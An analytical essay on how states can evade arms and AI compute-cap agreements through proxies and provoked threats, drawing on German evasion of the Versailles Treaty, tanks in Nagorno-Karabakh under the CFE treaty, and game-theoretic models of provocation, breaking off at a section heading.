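# Evading Limits on Military and AI Capability Through Proxies and Provocation

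## How a limit can be evaded through someone else

A capability-limiting agreement caps or bans a military or technological capability, such as troops, warships, missiles or, in several recent proposals, the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. States that join the agreement are parties to it, and states that do not are non-parties. A party that wants more than the agreement permits can leave, cheat in secret on its own soil, or work through someone else. To work through someone else, it can either have another state, a company or an armed group hold the forbidden capability on its behalf, or stir up a threat abroad and then claim that the threat entitles it to build the forbidden capability itself.

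The well-known precedent for the first method is Germany, which trained airmen and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, although the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force or tanks. The second method is harder to document. States have secretly sponsored armed groups, and states have cited outside threats to escape treaty limits, but there may be no proven case of a state secretly sponsoring a threat and then citing it to claim an exception to a limit.

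### The parts of a limit

A limit has to specify whom it binds, what it counts, where it applies, who checks compliance, and which exceptions it allows. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement on AI between the United States and China that illustrates most of these choices. It binds the two states, which in turn bind their laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters through national law. It counts the computation that specified chips perform in a training run. To check compliance, a joint technical secretariat receives tamper-evident records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access to a site when something looks wrong. A laboratory may exceed the computation threshold if it declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring, so the agreement gives warning of large training runs, which is weaker than capping them.

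Daley concedes that its weakness is geography. To work, it would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services and pieces of distributed training runs. A proxy exploits gaps in whom the rules cover and where they apply. Rules that bind State A's government and companies may not reach a foreign company that A's government secretly pays, and rules that count the computing on A's territory may miss the computing that A rents abroad.

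A party can evade a limit by provoking an event that triggers an exception to it. Many arms treaties let a party exceed a cap, or withdraw, when outside events endanger it. The naval treaties of the 1930s, for example, contained "escalator clauses" that let a party build more when another power exceeded the limits. These terms are reasonable, since few governments will give up the means to respond to a rival that never signed.

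### Two schemes, defined

A proxy is a state, company, armed group or other intermediary that acts for a sponsor. The sponsor funds, directs, supplies or encourages the proxy, and hides or denies its own role.

In the first scheme, *proxy-held capability*, a party gets a proxy to build or keep something that the agreement forbids the party itself to have, retains some way to use or benefit from it, and hides or denies the connection. A state that sells missiles to a neighbour and has no further claim on them is not using this scheme, because it has spread a capability without retaining it, though the sale may breach some other promise.

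*Proxy provocation* is a sponsor's use of a proxy to create a threat to which the sponsor then claims it must respond. To evade a limit this way, the sponsor must help produce the threat through the proxy, cite that threat as its reason for exceeding the limit, and conceal its own part. The proxy need not know about the plan. It may believe in its own cause and welcome the money. The proxy's programme only has to look dangerous, and need not produce anything useful to the sponsor.

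Both schemes begin with secret support flowing abroad, but they differ in what has to stay secret. A sponsor that wants to hold a capability through a proxy would prefer that nobody notice the programme, while a sponsor that wants a provocation needs people to notice it and has to hide only the money, chips and instructions that link it to the sponsor. Better surveillance of non-parties makes a hidden capability harder to keep, but it can also give a provocateur independent evidence of the threat it helped create.

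### States A, B and C

Suppose that States A and B agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may train an AI model with more than 10^24 operations. During training, computers run examples through the model and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, again and again. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. The total over the whole run is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

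training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to almost exactly 10^24. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 (a data-centre chip released in 2022) can manage in training, would get there in about 29 days. So the invented cap is low by the standards of the leading laboratories, and a small country with a rich backer could exceed it.

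A and B fear what a model might be able to do, not the amount of computation used to train it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a large training run, as Daley points out, requires chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already uses computation as a measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

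Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, though. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and a finished model can gain new abilities without further training when it spends more computation on each question. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a compute cap like the one in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and accepts that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. For A and B, the size of a foreign training run is therefore an imperfect guide to the danger it poses, which leaves A some room to exaggerate.

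Finally, suppose that the agreement lets a party exceed the cap when AI development in a non-party endangers that party's security, and that State C has not joined. The scheme could then work as follows.

1. An investment fund that A's intelligence service secretly controls puts money into an AI company in C.
2. The company buys chips, leases a data centre and trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the cap. C breaks no promise, because it made none.
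3. If A wants the capability, the company sends it a copy of the weights. A now has a model that it could not have trained lawfully at home. This is proxy-held capability, and A can stop here.
4. If A wants permission to build, it lets the project become known. Its officials warn of C's alarming progress.
5. A notifies B that it is invoking the exception, and trains a model above the cap at home and in the open.
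6. B has to decide whether to believe A. If B accepts the claim, A has escaped the limit. If B answers with a large run of its own, little remains of the cap for either of them.

Nothing prevents A from doing both with the same project, taking the weights at step 3 and raising the alarm afterwards.

### Neighbouring cases

Several other kinds of conduct end with A holding more than 10^24 operations' worth of model, and they call for different remedies.

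| Case | What State A does | What State A conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | Leaves the agreement on its stated terms, then builds | Nothing |
| Secret cheating at home | Trains above the cap in a data centre of its own | The training run |
| Proxy-held capability | Pays for the project in C and keeps the use of it | Its link to the project, and often the project too |
| Proxy provocation | Pays for the project in C, then cites it as a reason to exceed the cap | Its link to the project |
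| False-flag attack | Has its own agents commit a hostile act and blames C | Who committed the act |
| Pretext without a proxy | Seizes on a project in C that it had no part in | Its real reason for building |
| Honest response | Exceeds the cap because a project it did not cause endangers it | Nothing that bears on the claim |

A false flag can be hard to tell from a provocation, and the useful test is who really acted. If a company in C, with its own managers and aims, trains the model with A's money, then C does have a dangerous project and A has provoked it. If A's own engineers run the cluster through a shell company in C's capital, the apparent threat from C actually comes from A, and the case is closer to a false flag.

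A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, whether or not a proxy is involved. A provocation normally involves a pretext, but it can happen without one. For example, C's company might escape its sponsor's control and sell its model to A's enemies. If this sincerely frightened A's government, its fear would not be a pretext, but A would still be asking B to release it from a limit because of a danger that A had paid for and was still hiding.

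### Honest response or fraud

To B, the honest case and the fraudulent one can look identical for months, because in both C has a large project, A says it feels threatened, and A builds. The honest case is plausible. Finke's example of a representative reason to withdraw from an AI agreement is a non-signatory, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build the facilities. This matches State C, except that Finke's example has no sponsor. He also warns that organisations with money at stake would work to satisfy any formal condition for relaxing the limit, whatever its drafters had intended. He is referring to non-state actors, but a government with the same motive has more resources.

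The facts that distinguish these cases are mostly found in A, and they include who paid for the chips in C and who supplied the engineers. If the support came from C's own treasury or from investors with no tie to A, the claim of fraud fails. If it came from A's intelligence service, the next question is what the officials who invoked the exception knew. If a private investor in A financed the company without any government involvement, A was perhaps careless but did not commit fraud.

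The size of the contribution also matters. If A's fund supplied a twentieth of the money for a project that C would have completed anyway, the threat would have arisen without A, and A's need to respond may be genuine. A's silence about the payments would still deprive B of a fact it needs to judge A's claim. If the project would have collapsed without A's money, A cannot argue that the threat would have arisen anyway.

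A's conduct before it responds to C is probably the most telling evidence B can get. If A is sponsoring C, it can shrink the threat by cutting off its support. An honest A can't do that, so it has to try other things, such as sharing its intelligence with B, pressing C to join, and asking suppliers to stop selling chips there. A government that skips all of this and goes straight to building deserves suspicion. Early preparation is weaker evidence, because careful governments plan for emergencies and the cluster that A would use for a forbidden run may already serve permitted research and commercial products, as Daley notes of such installations generally.

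Daley distinguishes detecting a clandestine cluster from accounting for and attributing a run spread across firms or jurisdictions. Attribution means establishing who did an act and, in law, whether it counts as the act of a state. The distinction applies to B, which can locate the data centre in C exactly and still not know whose project it is.

### AI agreements as of December 2026

No binding cap of this kind between states is publicly known as of early December 2026. In the United States, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials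 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these terms caps capability, and no other state takes part.

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to take up comprehensive AI governance. Trump and Xi Jinping went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that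 use AI. No written statement from the meeting contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese news agency's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. The understanding Bessent described is oral and has no agreed count, inspector or stated exceptions, so it contains very little to evade.

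Wider talks have not produced a cap either. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules. Two companies have gone further than the governments, though their plans and proposals bind no state. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next flagship model, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

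Unilateral US controls on China's access to advanced chips are the closest thing to a limit already in force between the two powers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened these controls on 16 November, and that the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. So computing capacity in a third country is already a practical concern for a government that wants to limit a rival's AI.

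## Building forbidden forces through foreign hosts, companies and irregular units

Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles partly by training airmen and tank crews in the Soviet Union. German engineers also designed submarines in the Netherlands for yards in Spain and Finland to build, and for two years the army drilled tens of thousands of extra soldiers at home who were officially civilian labourers. These evasions are unusually well documented because the Allies captured the files in 1945 and because German officers, proud of what they had done, had already written histories of it.

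### What the treaty forbade, and where

The Treaty of Versailles took effect on 10 January 1920. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) reproduces its limits on the German army: 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions, with no conscription and no General Staff. The navy could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Germany could have no submarines, tanks, poison gas or air force.

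The wording of these bans mattered once Germans began to work abroad. Article 198, which the French Senate quotes, provides that "the armed forces of Germany must not include any military or naval air forces", which applies wherever those forces are. But Article 171 banned making tanks in Germany or importing them into the country, and Article 191 banned building or acquiring submarines in Germany. A German engineer who designed a submarine in The Hague could say he was breaking neither article. One naval officer came close to this argument when he was interrogated for the Nuremberg trials (The Holocaust History Project, 1945). He said the navy had always meant to keep to the letter of the treaty and had developed its submarines in Holland, Spain and Finland.

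Article 179 closed part of this gap, much as modern non-circumvention clauses do. Germany promised to send no military, naval or air mission to any foreign country, and to stop its nationals from leaving to join or train foreign forces. The Allies promised in return not to hire German instructors. But the article mainly addressed Germans who might teach foreigners, and did not clearly cover those who went abroad to learn or to design weapons. The promise not to hire Germans also bound only the Allied and Associated Powers, so it did not apply to the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden or Finland.

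Germans also taught abroad despite the ban. Turkey hired German naval and army advisers in 1925, and *Alman Belgelerine Göre Erken Dönem Cumhuriyet Dönemi Bahriyesi Bağlamında Türk-Alman İlişkileri* (Alkan, 2021), based mainly on German military archives, describes how the two governments arranged it. The German Foreign Ministry and military command stayed out of the talks so that nobody could accuse them of a breach. Turkey's ambassador in Berlin chose the men with help from a retired German colonel. The officers left German service before they went, and after two years they were replaced by others who had also left it. By 1939 Germany took few such precautions. The notes to the US State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)* list German military missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador.

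### A submarine office in The Hague

In 1922 three German shipyards founded a design company in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), or "engineering office for shipbuilding". Alkan found that its managers and most of its staff were German, although the company looked Dutch. They designed submarines in The Hague, and a yard in Rotterdam assembled them for foreign navies, including two ordered by Turkey. Finland built four of its own with the office's support, using parts from German firms. Article 170 forbade Germany to export war material of any kind, so the parts appear to have breached the treaty even if the drawings did not.

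Sources differ on when the German state began sponsoring IvS. *Reichsmarine (Navy) Rearmament* dates the navy's subsidies to 1922, while *The Inter-War Years*, a history of the U-boat arm, dates the Naval Ministry's funding to 1925. If the later date is right, IvS began as a business that gave unemployed submarine engineers work, and the navy turned it into a proxy afterwards.

The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based on captured naval documents, describes how the German navy financed its evasion. In early 1923 Captain Walther Lohmann, a logistics officer, took charge of the navy's secret funds. The largest part, at least $25 million, came from the sale of warships and submarines that Germany had scrapped on Allied orders, so disarmament helped pay for the evasion. Lohmann bought control of a Berlin bank and paid for his projects through it. IvS kept in touch with naval headquarters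 through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz.

The navy benefited first from IvS's designs and then from working prototypes. According to Alkan, IvS shared its drawings with the navy while it was building for its customers, so that Germany could use them quickly if war came. In the example of States A, B and C, this corresponds to the copy of the model's weights that the company sends home. In 1926 Lohmann and Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for a yard in Cádiz to build a medium-sized submarine to an IvS design. Its torpedo tubes were meant to eliminate the air bubble that usually gave away a submarine's position when it fired. A yard in Finland built a smaller boat of about 250 tons. Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, an outline that prosecutors used at Nuremberg, lists this boat alongside preparations for rapid assembly and the training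 of submarine crews in Spain and Finland. It also lists a submarine school that the navy opened in 1932 and disguised as a school for anti-submarine warfare.

Those preparations allowed the German navy to commission a submarine quickly in 1935. Britain agreed on 18 June that Germany could have submarines again, and the navy commissioned its first new one, a close relative of the Finnish boat, eleven days later.

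The hosts cooperated for their own reasons, and their governments did not have to share Germany's aims or even know all of them. The Rotterdam yard got orders, Spain got a torpedo factory, and Finland and Turkey got modern submarines and Germans who knew how to operate them. Turkey had also negotiated with Britain, but British officers asked for enormous salaries. Alkan adds that Germany, unlike Britain, seemed to have no colonial ambitions in the region at the time.

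### Guns in Sweden, pilots and tanks in the Soviet Union

Krupp, the largest German arms maker, could produce only a narrow range of guns at home after 1919. It passed patents and designs to Bofors, a Swedish gunmaker, in return for shares, which came to about a third of the company by the mid-1920s. Krupp's engineers could then keep developing artillery in Sweden, outside the reach of Allied inspectors. In the usual account, a team came home in 1931 with the design that became the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun. The arrangement ended in the 1930s, when Sweden restricted foreign ownership of arms firms and Krupp gave up its stake.

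The Soviet Union offered Germany space to fly and shoot unseen, which a company could not. The German defence ministry set up a special section for work there in 1921, and the aircraft maker Junkers agreed in November 1922 to build aircraft there. From 1925 to 1933 German airmen trained at Lipetsk, about 400 kilometres south of Moscow, mostly on Dutch-built Fokker fighters. The usual estimates are that about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers trained there. A 1926 agreement led to a tank school, Kama, near Kazan, which did not begin regular courses until 1929 and closed in 1933 after training only a few dozen Germans. A plan to manufacture poison gas also made little progress, partly because German companies hesitated to invest in Soviet ventures.

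Alkan writes that, as part of the bargain over tank work, Germany shared its own tank technology with the Soviets, and Soviet officers learned beside the Germans. This badly hurt Germany later, but in the 1920s both governments were outcasts that wanted modern armies.

Lipetsk and Kama were German schools on Soviet soil more than Soviet forces acting for Germany, and they mainly produced trained men. A pilot went home as a civilian or an ordinary officer and brought back nothing an inspector could count.

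### The labour battalions and the Polish border

The army also looked for extra men at home. Until 1921 it had the Freikorps, volunteer units that demobilised soldiers had formed after the war. That May the Freikorps fought Polish insurgents in Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland both claimed, and France demanded that Germany stop supporting the Freikorps. The Allies had just threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations and incomplete disarmament. President Friedrich Ebert banned the Freikorps within a day of the French demand.

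General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army, then used the treaty itself as cover. Article 206 required Germany to provide labour for the disarmament work, such as collecting and destroying weapons. So the army hired "labour battalions" on short civilian contracts, put them in army uniforms, housed them with regular units, and trained them. When the battalions searched for illegal weapons, they kept the good ones and handed the useless ones to the Allies. Within two years Bruno Buchrucker, whom the army employed on a private contract, built up a core of about 2,000 men, plus 18,000 on call who had taken courses of four to six weeks. By September 1923 this "Black Reichswehr" (the Reichswehr was the legal armed forces) had grown to an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 men, at least half as many as the treaty allowed the whole army.

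The men took the army's orders and lived beside its soldiers, so the battalions differed little from direct, secret cheating at home. Their civilian status made them deniable but also hard to control. The army could not punish them under military law, and prosecuting a man in an ordinary court for revealing a secret arms dump would have exposed the dump. Members murdered suspected informers instead. On 1 October 1923 Buchrucker led several hundred members in an attempted coup. Regular troops put it down, and Seeckt dissolved the battalions.

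The army's fear of Poland was largely real. Germans had fought Polish insurgents in 1921. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr, Lithuanian troops occupied Memel, a port that Germany had lost at Versailles, and Poland demanded a change to the border. An army of 100,000 could not have held off France and Poland together, and the treaty made that army responsible for controlling the frontiers. The labour battalions expanded greatly in those same months, which is consistent with real alarm.

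But fear of Poland does not account for everything the generals did in its name. It explains the men with rifles and field guns in 1923, but it is a poor explanation for a submarine in Cádiz. The navy began preparing for new submarines in 1920, by Scherff's account, before the fighting in Upper Silesia and long before the crisis of 1923. The army's leaders regarded 100,000 men as a starting point for a larger force, whatever Poland did. In a memorandum of September 1922, Seeckt called Poland's existence intolerable and wrote that it had to disappear, which went well beyond wanting to hold a border. He also disbanded his extra men in October 1923 when they threatened the government, although Poland was no weaker than it had been in September.

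Germany rarely used the Polish danger as a public excuse because it was still denying that the battalions existed. But Seeckt defended them and the need for secrecy in a letter to a court that was trying some of their members for murder. In 1935 and 1936, Hitler's government publicly gave its reasons for rearming.

### Why the Allies missed or tolerated it

Allied control commissions could inspect any place in Germany but had no right to visit The Hague, Cádiz or Lipetsk. They left Germany on 31 January 1927, and the air school at Lipetsk operated for another six years.

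Inspectors noticed many of the violations inside Germany. As late as March 1931, according to the US State Department's notes to the treaty, the Allied ambassadors' conference was still dissatisfied with Germany's record on two articles, one barring clubs and schools from military training and the other banning preparations for mobilisation. Acting on such findings was harder. France was anxious, but many in Britain thought it worried too much, and the diplomat Harold Nicolson dismissed French fears in 1929. By then Germany had signed the Locarno treaties and joined the League of Nations, and a quarrel about a Dutch design office would have risked that reconciliation for what looked like a small gain.

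The CIA article similarly concludes that either British and French intelligence had missed the navy's secret projects or, more likely, policymakers in London and Paris had chosen to ignore them. The evidence is indirect. The German Foreign Ministry's files contained no record of conversations with either embassy about the affair, and the author had no access to British or French diplomatic reports.

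### Exposure and the Weltbühne trial

German journalists and politicians exposed large parts of the programme while it was still running. In 1925 a former member of the Black Reichswehr described its activities, including the murders, in the *Weltbühne*, a left-wing weekly. On 16 December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced the secret work with the Soviet army and right-wing groups in a speech to parliament. The government fell, but the defence minister, Otto Gessler, kept his post in the next one. The Allied inspectors left Germany about six weeks after the speech.

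In August 1927 Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, discovered that a failing film company could still get credit because Lohmann was subsidising it. Lohmann had also subsidised a bacon exporter and a scheme to make motor fuel from potatoes, hoping that profits would refill his secret funds. The ventures lost money, and nobody had the authority to stop him. Wenkel thought the film subsidy was meant to strengthen the political right. He did not discover that Lohmann was also involved in building submarines in Spain, though he named the bank that could have led him to them. A Communist deputy told parliament about the submarines, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a capitalist plot against the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone listened.

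Gessler and the head of the navy resigned, and the scandal ended Lohmann's career. The cabinet then improved the programme's bookkeeping by setting up a commission, which included the finance minister and the chief auditor, to supervise the secret projects of both services. Spending on the navy's illegal work rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, according to the CIA article. Officers had hidden much of the work from their own government before the scandal, but in Scherff's outline, they then continued with the government's tacit approval and hid it only from parliament.

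The best-known exposure concerned the air force. On 12 March 1929 the *Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer, under a false name. Most of it was about civil aviation, but the last page and a half described links between the army and the aircraft industry, including a secret military department at an airfield near Berlin and a coastal flying unit that used the airline Lufthansa as cover.

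If the government ignored the article, more details might come out, including the work in the Soviet Union, but prosecuting would confirm the story. With a disarmament conference coming up in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry delayed the case for more than two years. In November 1931 Germany's highest court tried Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, behind closed doors. Government witnesses testified that the information was true and should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to prove that foreign governments already knew it, but the judges refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. The judges held that a citizen could not denounce his country's treaty violations on his own initiative, and they sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

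Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him, and the Nazis sent him to a concentration camp the next year. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935. After the sentencing, the *New York Evening Post* remarked that critics of Germany would cite the court more than the article, since the sentence confirmed the information's importance. Foreign governments still did nothing about the air force.

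Public exposure forced several ministers and officers from their posts and sent journalists to prison, but it stopped none of the foreign projects. The one quick success was the 1921 ban on the Freikorps, which came after the Allies combined their complaint with a threat to occupy territory. It was only a partial success, because Seeckt replaced the Freikorps with the labour battalions that year.

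### How much the proxies added

Accounts of the military value differ, and several come from people with a stake in the answer. Erich Raeder, who led the navy from 1928, was on trial for his life at Nuremberg when he admitted the violations but called them mostly minor, according to the judgment on PHDN, a French history site. Scherff's outline, written when evading Versailles was something to boast about, treats Lohmann's activities as a foundation for the rapid building after 1935. The CIA article, an outside account, rates the submarine and aircraft work as extremely important for the later navy and air force. Alkan calls the friendship with the Soviet Union a turning point in getting round the limits on the army and the air force.

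Other military historians consider the secret effort small and inefficient until the early 1930s, and the figures support this view. In the spring of 1931, after ten years of work in the Soviet Union, the German army had ten tanks, all still under test. In the preface to the navy's own secret history, read out at Nuremberg and available in the transcript on PHDN (1945), the compiler conceded that such plans could succeed "only to a small degree" without the united strength of the nation behind them. He was writing to honour the men who did the work, so he had no motive to belittle it.

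Both judgments can be right, because they measure different things. By 1932 the proxies had given Germany almost no usable force, too little to affect France's ability to defeat it. But their designs, prototypes and instructors let Hitler's government begin mass production years earlier than it could have from nothing. The number of years is a guess, because German industry and the legal army of 100,000, which trained its men as future leaders, would have supplied much of the expertise anyway. The submarines are the strongest evidence that the proxies saved time, since the navy had legally owned none for fifteen years and commissioned one within two weeks of getting permission.

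### Tanks that counted against no ceiling

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had a different weakness. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it in 1990 to cap tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors divided its quota, and Armenia and Azerbaijan each accepted a ceiling of 220 tanks. The two were then at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. The Armenian side won in 1994, and an unrecognised Karabakh government kept its own army until Azerbaijan retook the region in 2023.

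By Azerbaijan's count, the army in Karabakh had more than 300 tanks, more than either Azerbaijan or Armenia could lawfully hold. Outsiders had no good way to check. Azerbaijan could not escort inspectors into territory it did not control, and Armenia maintained that the army was not its own. As a result, no party declared the tanks, even though they were inside the area the CFE treaty covered. Unlike the Versailles inspectors, who had no rights beyond the German border, CFE inspectors had rights in Karabakh, but no government was able or willing to let them in.

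The documents on where the equipment came from are incomplete. Some of it was left over from Soviet units, and Karabakh's forces captured some from Azerbaijan. The clearest evidence of secret supply concerns Russian shipments to Armenia. In 1997 Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's parliament, disclosed that Russia had sent Armenia about $1 billion worth of weapons without payment over the previous few years, including 84 tanks. His disclosure did not establish how many of them, if any, went on to Karabakh. Armenia's general military support for Karabakh is well attested, and the European Court of Human Rights relied on it in a 2015 judgment. The public evidence does not settle whether Armenia also used Karabakh to keep tanks off its own books. Armenia would probably have armed its ally in that war whatever the treaty allowed, and the number of tanks it declared stayed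 well below its ceiling.

Other breakaway regions also held uncounted weapons. Separatists in Transnistria, a strip of Moldova, armed themselves largely from the depots of a Soviet army that Russia had taken over. Russia was also the main backer of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which broke away from Georgia. These regions held few weapons compared with the tens of thousands of tanks that the treaty regulated across Europe, but the numbers were large locally. Azerbaijan later declared more tanks and artillery than its own ceilings allowed, citing the occupation of its territory. It had not staged this provocation, since it had not created the force in Karabakh, and it had reason to fear that force.

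## Using an intermediary to provoke a response

Azerbaijan exceeded its ceilings and cited a threat it had not created. A government with no such threat to cite could create one by funding a dangerous project in State C. Others could also fund such a project, but they would want different things from the alarm it caused.

### Who would pay for a threat

In the running example, State A sponsors the project because it wants its own limit lifted. A would like the agreement to keep binding State B, since an exception benefits A most if B does not build too.

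A spoiler, such as a nationalist faction in A's army or a company that loses money under the cap, wants the agreement to collapse and gains if B withdraws from it in anger. A third power, State D, might not care about the cap and just want A and B to fight. Strategists call this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that starts a reaction but is not changed by it.

These sponsors should behave differently once B reacts. A has reason to calm B down, while a spoiler or State D has reason to leak more alarming evidence. This difference helps only a little in judging A, because an honest A that feared C would also try to calm B down.

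### When a provocation works

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, worked out when an outsider can push two countries into a conflict that both leaders would rather avoid. In their model, two leaders choose at the same moment whether to act aggressively, for example by accumulating weapons, or peacefully. Each has a private cost of aggression, k, which the other leader cannot see. With numbers invented for illustration, a leader's payoffs are:

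| | Rival is aggressive | Rival is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | −k | 2 − k |
| Leader is peaceful | −6 | 0 |

A leader with k below 2 is aggressive whatever the rival does, and one with k above 6 is always peaceful. Leaders in between want to copy the rival. Economists call these choices strategic complements, because aggression by one leader makes aggression more attractive to the other. If the loss from being peaceful against an aggressive rival were smaller than the gain from exploiting a peaceful one, the choices would be strategic substitutes, and some leaders would back down from an aggressive rival.

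One of the countries now also has a provocateur, who knows his own leader's k and wants that leader to be aggressive and the rival to stay peaceful. He can only send a public message. Everyone knows what he wants, but his message still matters because of when he sends it. A provocation makes the rival more likely to be aggressive, which he dislikes, so he provokes only when it will tip his own leader from peace to aggression. The rival therefore learns from a provocation that the leader is about to turn aggressive, and turns aggressive in self-protection. The leader expects this and turns aggressive for the same reason.

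A provocateur can substantially reduce the chance of peace. Suppose each leader's k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Under Baliga and Sjöström's formulas, without a provocateur, each leader is aggressive a third of the time, and both stay peaceful in 44 per cent of cases. When there is a provocateur, he acts about a tenth of the time, when his leader's k is between roughly 3.4 and 4.4. His leader then always turns aggressive, and the rival does so 60 per cent of the time. Overall, the chance that both stay peaceful falls to 36 per cent.

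The provocateur does some harm even when he stays silent. The rival infers that the leader is not one of the waverers, who would all have stayed peaceful without a provocateur, and becomes slightly more aggressive. The provocateur leaves both leaders worse off, whatever their costs. But they can't agree to ignore him, because each would urge peace on the other even while planning to attack. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home.

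A provocateur who does not know his own leader's intentions takes a bigger risk, since he may make the rival more aggressive while his leader stays peaceful. Provocation fails when choices are strategic substitutes, because a message that made the rival more aggressive would make the provocateur's own leader back down.

The paper's evidence consists of cases that fit its model but do not test it. The paper attributes the December 2001 attack on India's parliament to militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which suited the militants. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI, so a provocation can raise tension even when the victim knows that a third party is responsible. A test would also have to count the times when extremists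 stayed quiet or failed, and would need a way to measure beforehand how close a leader was to changing course.

The model fits State A best if A's government is divided. Suppose A's intelligence service funds the project in C without telling the president. The president is then the wavering leader, and the service is the provocateur, helped by the president not knowing who is behind C. If the president ordered the scheme, no leader in A needs to be frightened into acting. A then does best when B does nothing, whereas the provocateur in the model needs B to become more threatening. A scheme to lift A's own limit can therefore work in conditions where the model's provocateur would be powerless.

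### Breaking an agreement by breaking trust

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, uses a game-theoretic model to explain why violence by extremist "spoilers" wrecks some peace processes and not others. It finds that extremists are most likely to succeed when the side they attack believes that the moderates it is negotiating with are strong.

An attack does more damage to a peace process when the target thinks its moderate partners are strong, although one might expect weak moderates to make the process more fragile. The target usually cannot see how hard the moderates tried to prevent the attack, so it has to decide whether they were unable or unwilling to stop it. If it thinks they are weak, it learns little about their intentions, but if it thinks they are strong, it concludes that they let the attack happen and will not keep their other promises either.

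Kydd and Walter's main case is the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), they point out that attacks by Hamas, the Islamist movement that opposed the accords, coincided with their ratification and implementation. In the autumn of 1993 Hamas set off four bombs and killed three Israelis, but the two sides went on implementing the first accord. Few Israelis then expected Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, to be able to stop every attack. But in January 1996 he won an election with 88 per cent of the vote and suddenly looked strong. Hamas began a new bombing campaign in February, Israeli support for the peace process fell, and the Labour government lost power in May.

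The sequence fits the theory, but it comes from one conflict and has other possible explanations. Israel had killed Hamas's chief bomb-maker in January 1996, so revenge could account for the timing. Labour's candidate lost by less than one percentage point, so the bombs may have decided the election, but so may many other factors. The 1998 case is perhaps more useful to a treaty drafter. Hamas carried out ten attacks between July and October, and Israel signed the Wye accord anyway. The accord made Israeli withdrawals conditional on Palestinian security measures and assigned the CIA to verify those measures, so Israel no longer had to judge Palestinian effort only by whether bombs went off.

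For an AI agreement, the theory implies that a government that tightly controls its companies is the easiest to discredit. If a company in country A trains a model above the cap, country B will ask whether A could have stopped it. The more control A appears to have, the more the breach looks like A's policy, even if a spoiler arranged it.

Kydd and Walter use "provocation" for a different strategy, in which terrorists goad a government into harming civilians so that moderates turn against it. That government is the victim of the scheme, whereas a government that uses proxy provocation devises it.

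### Getting two rivals to fight

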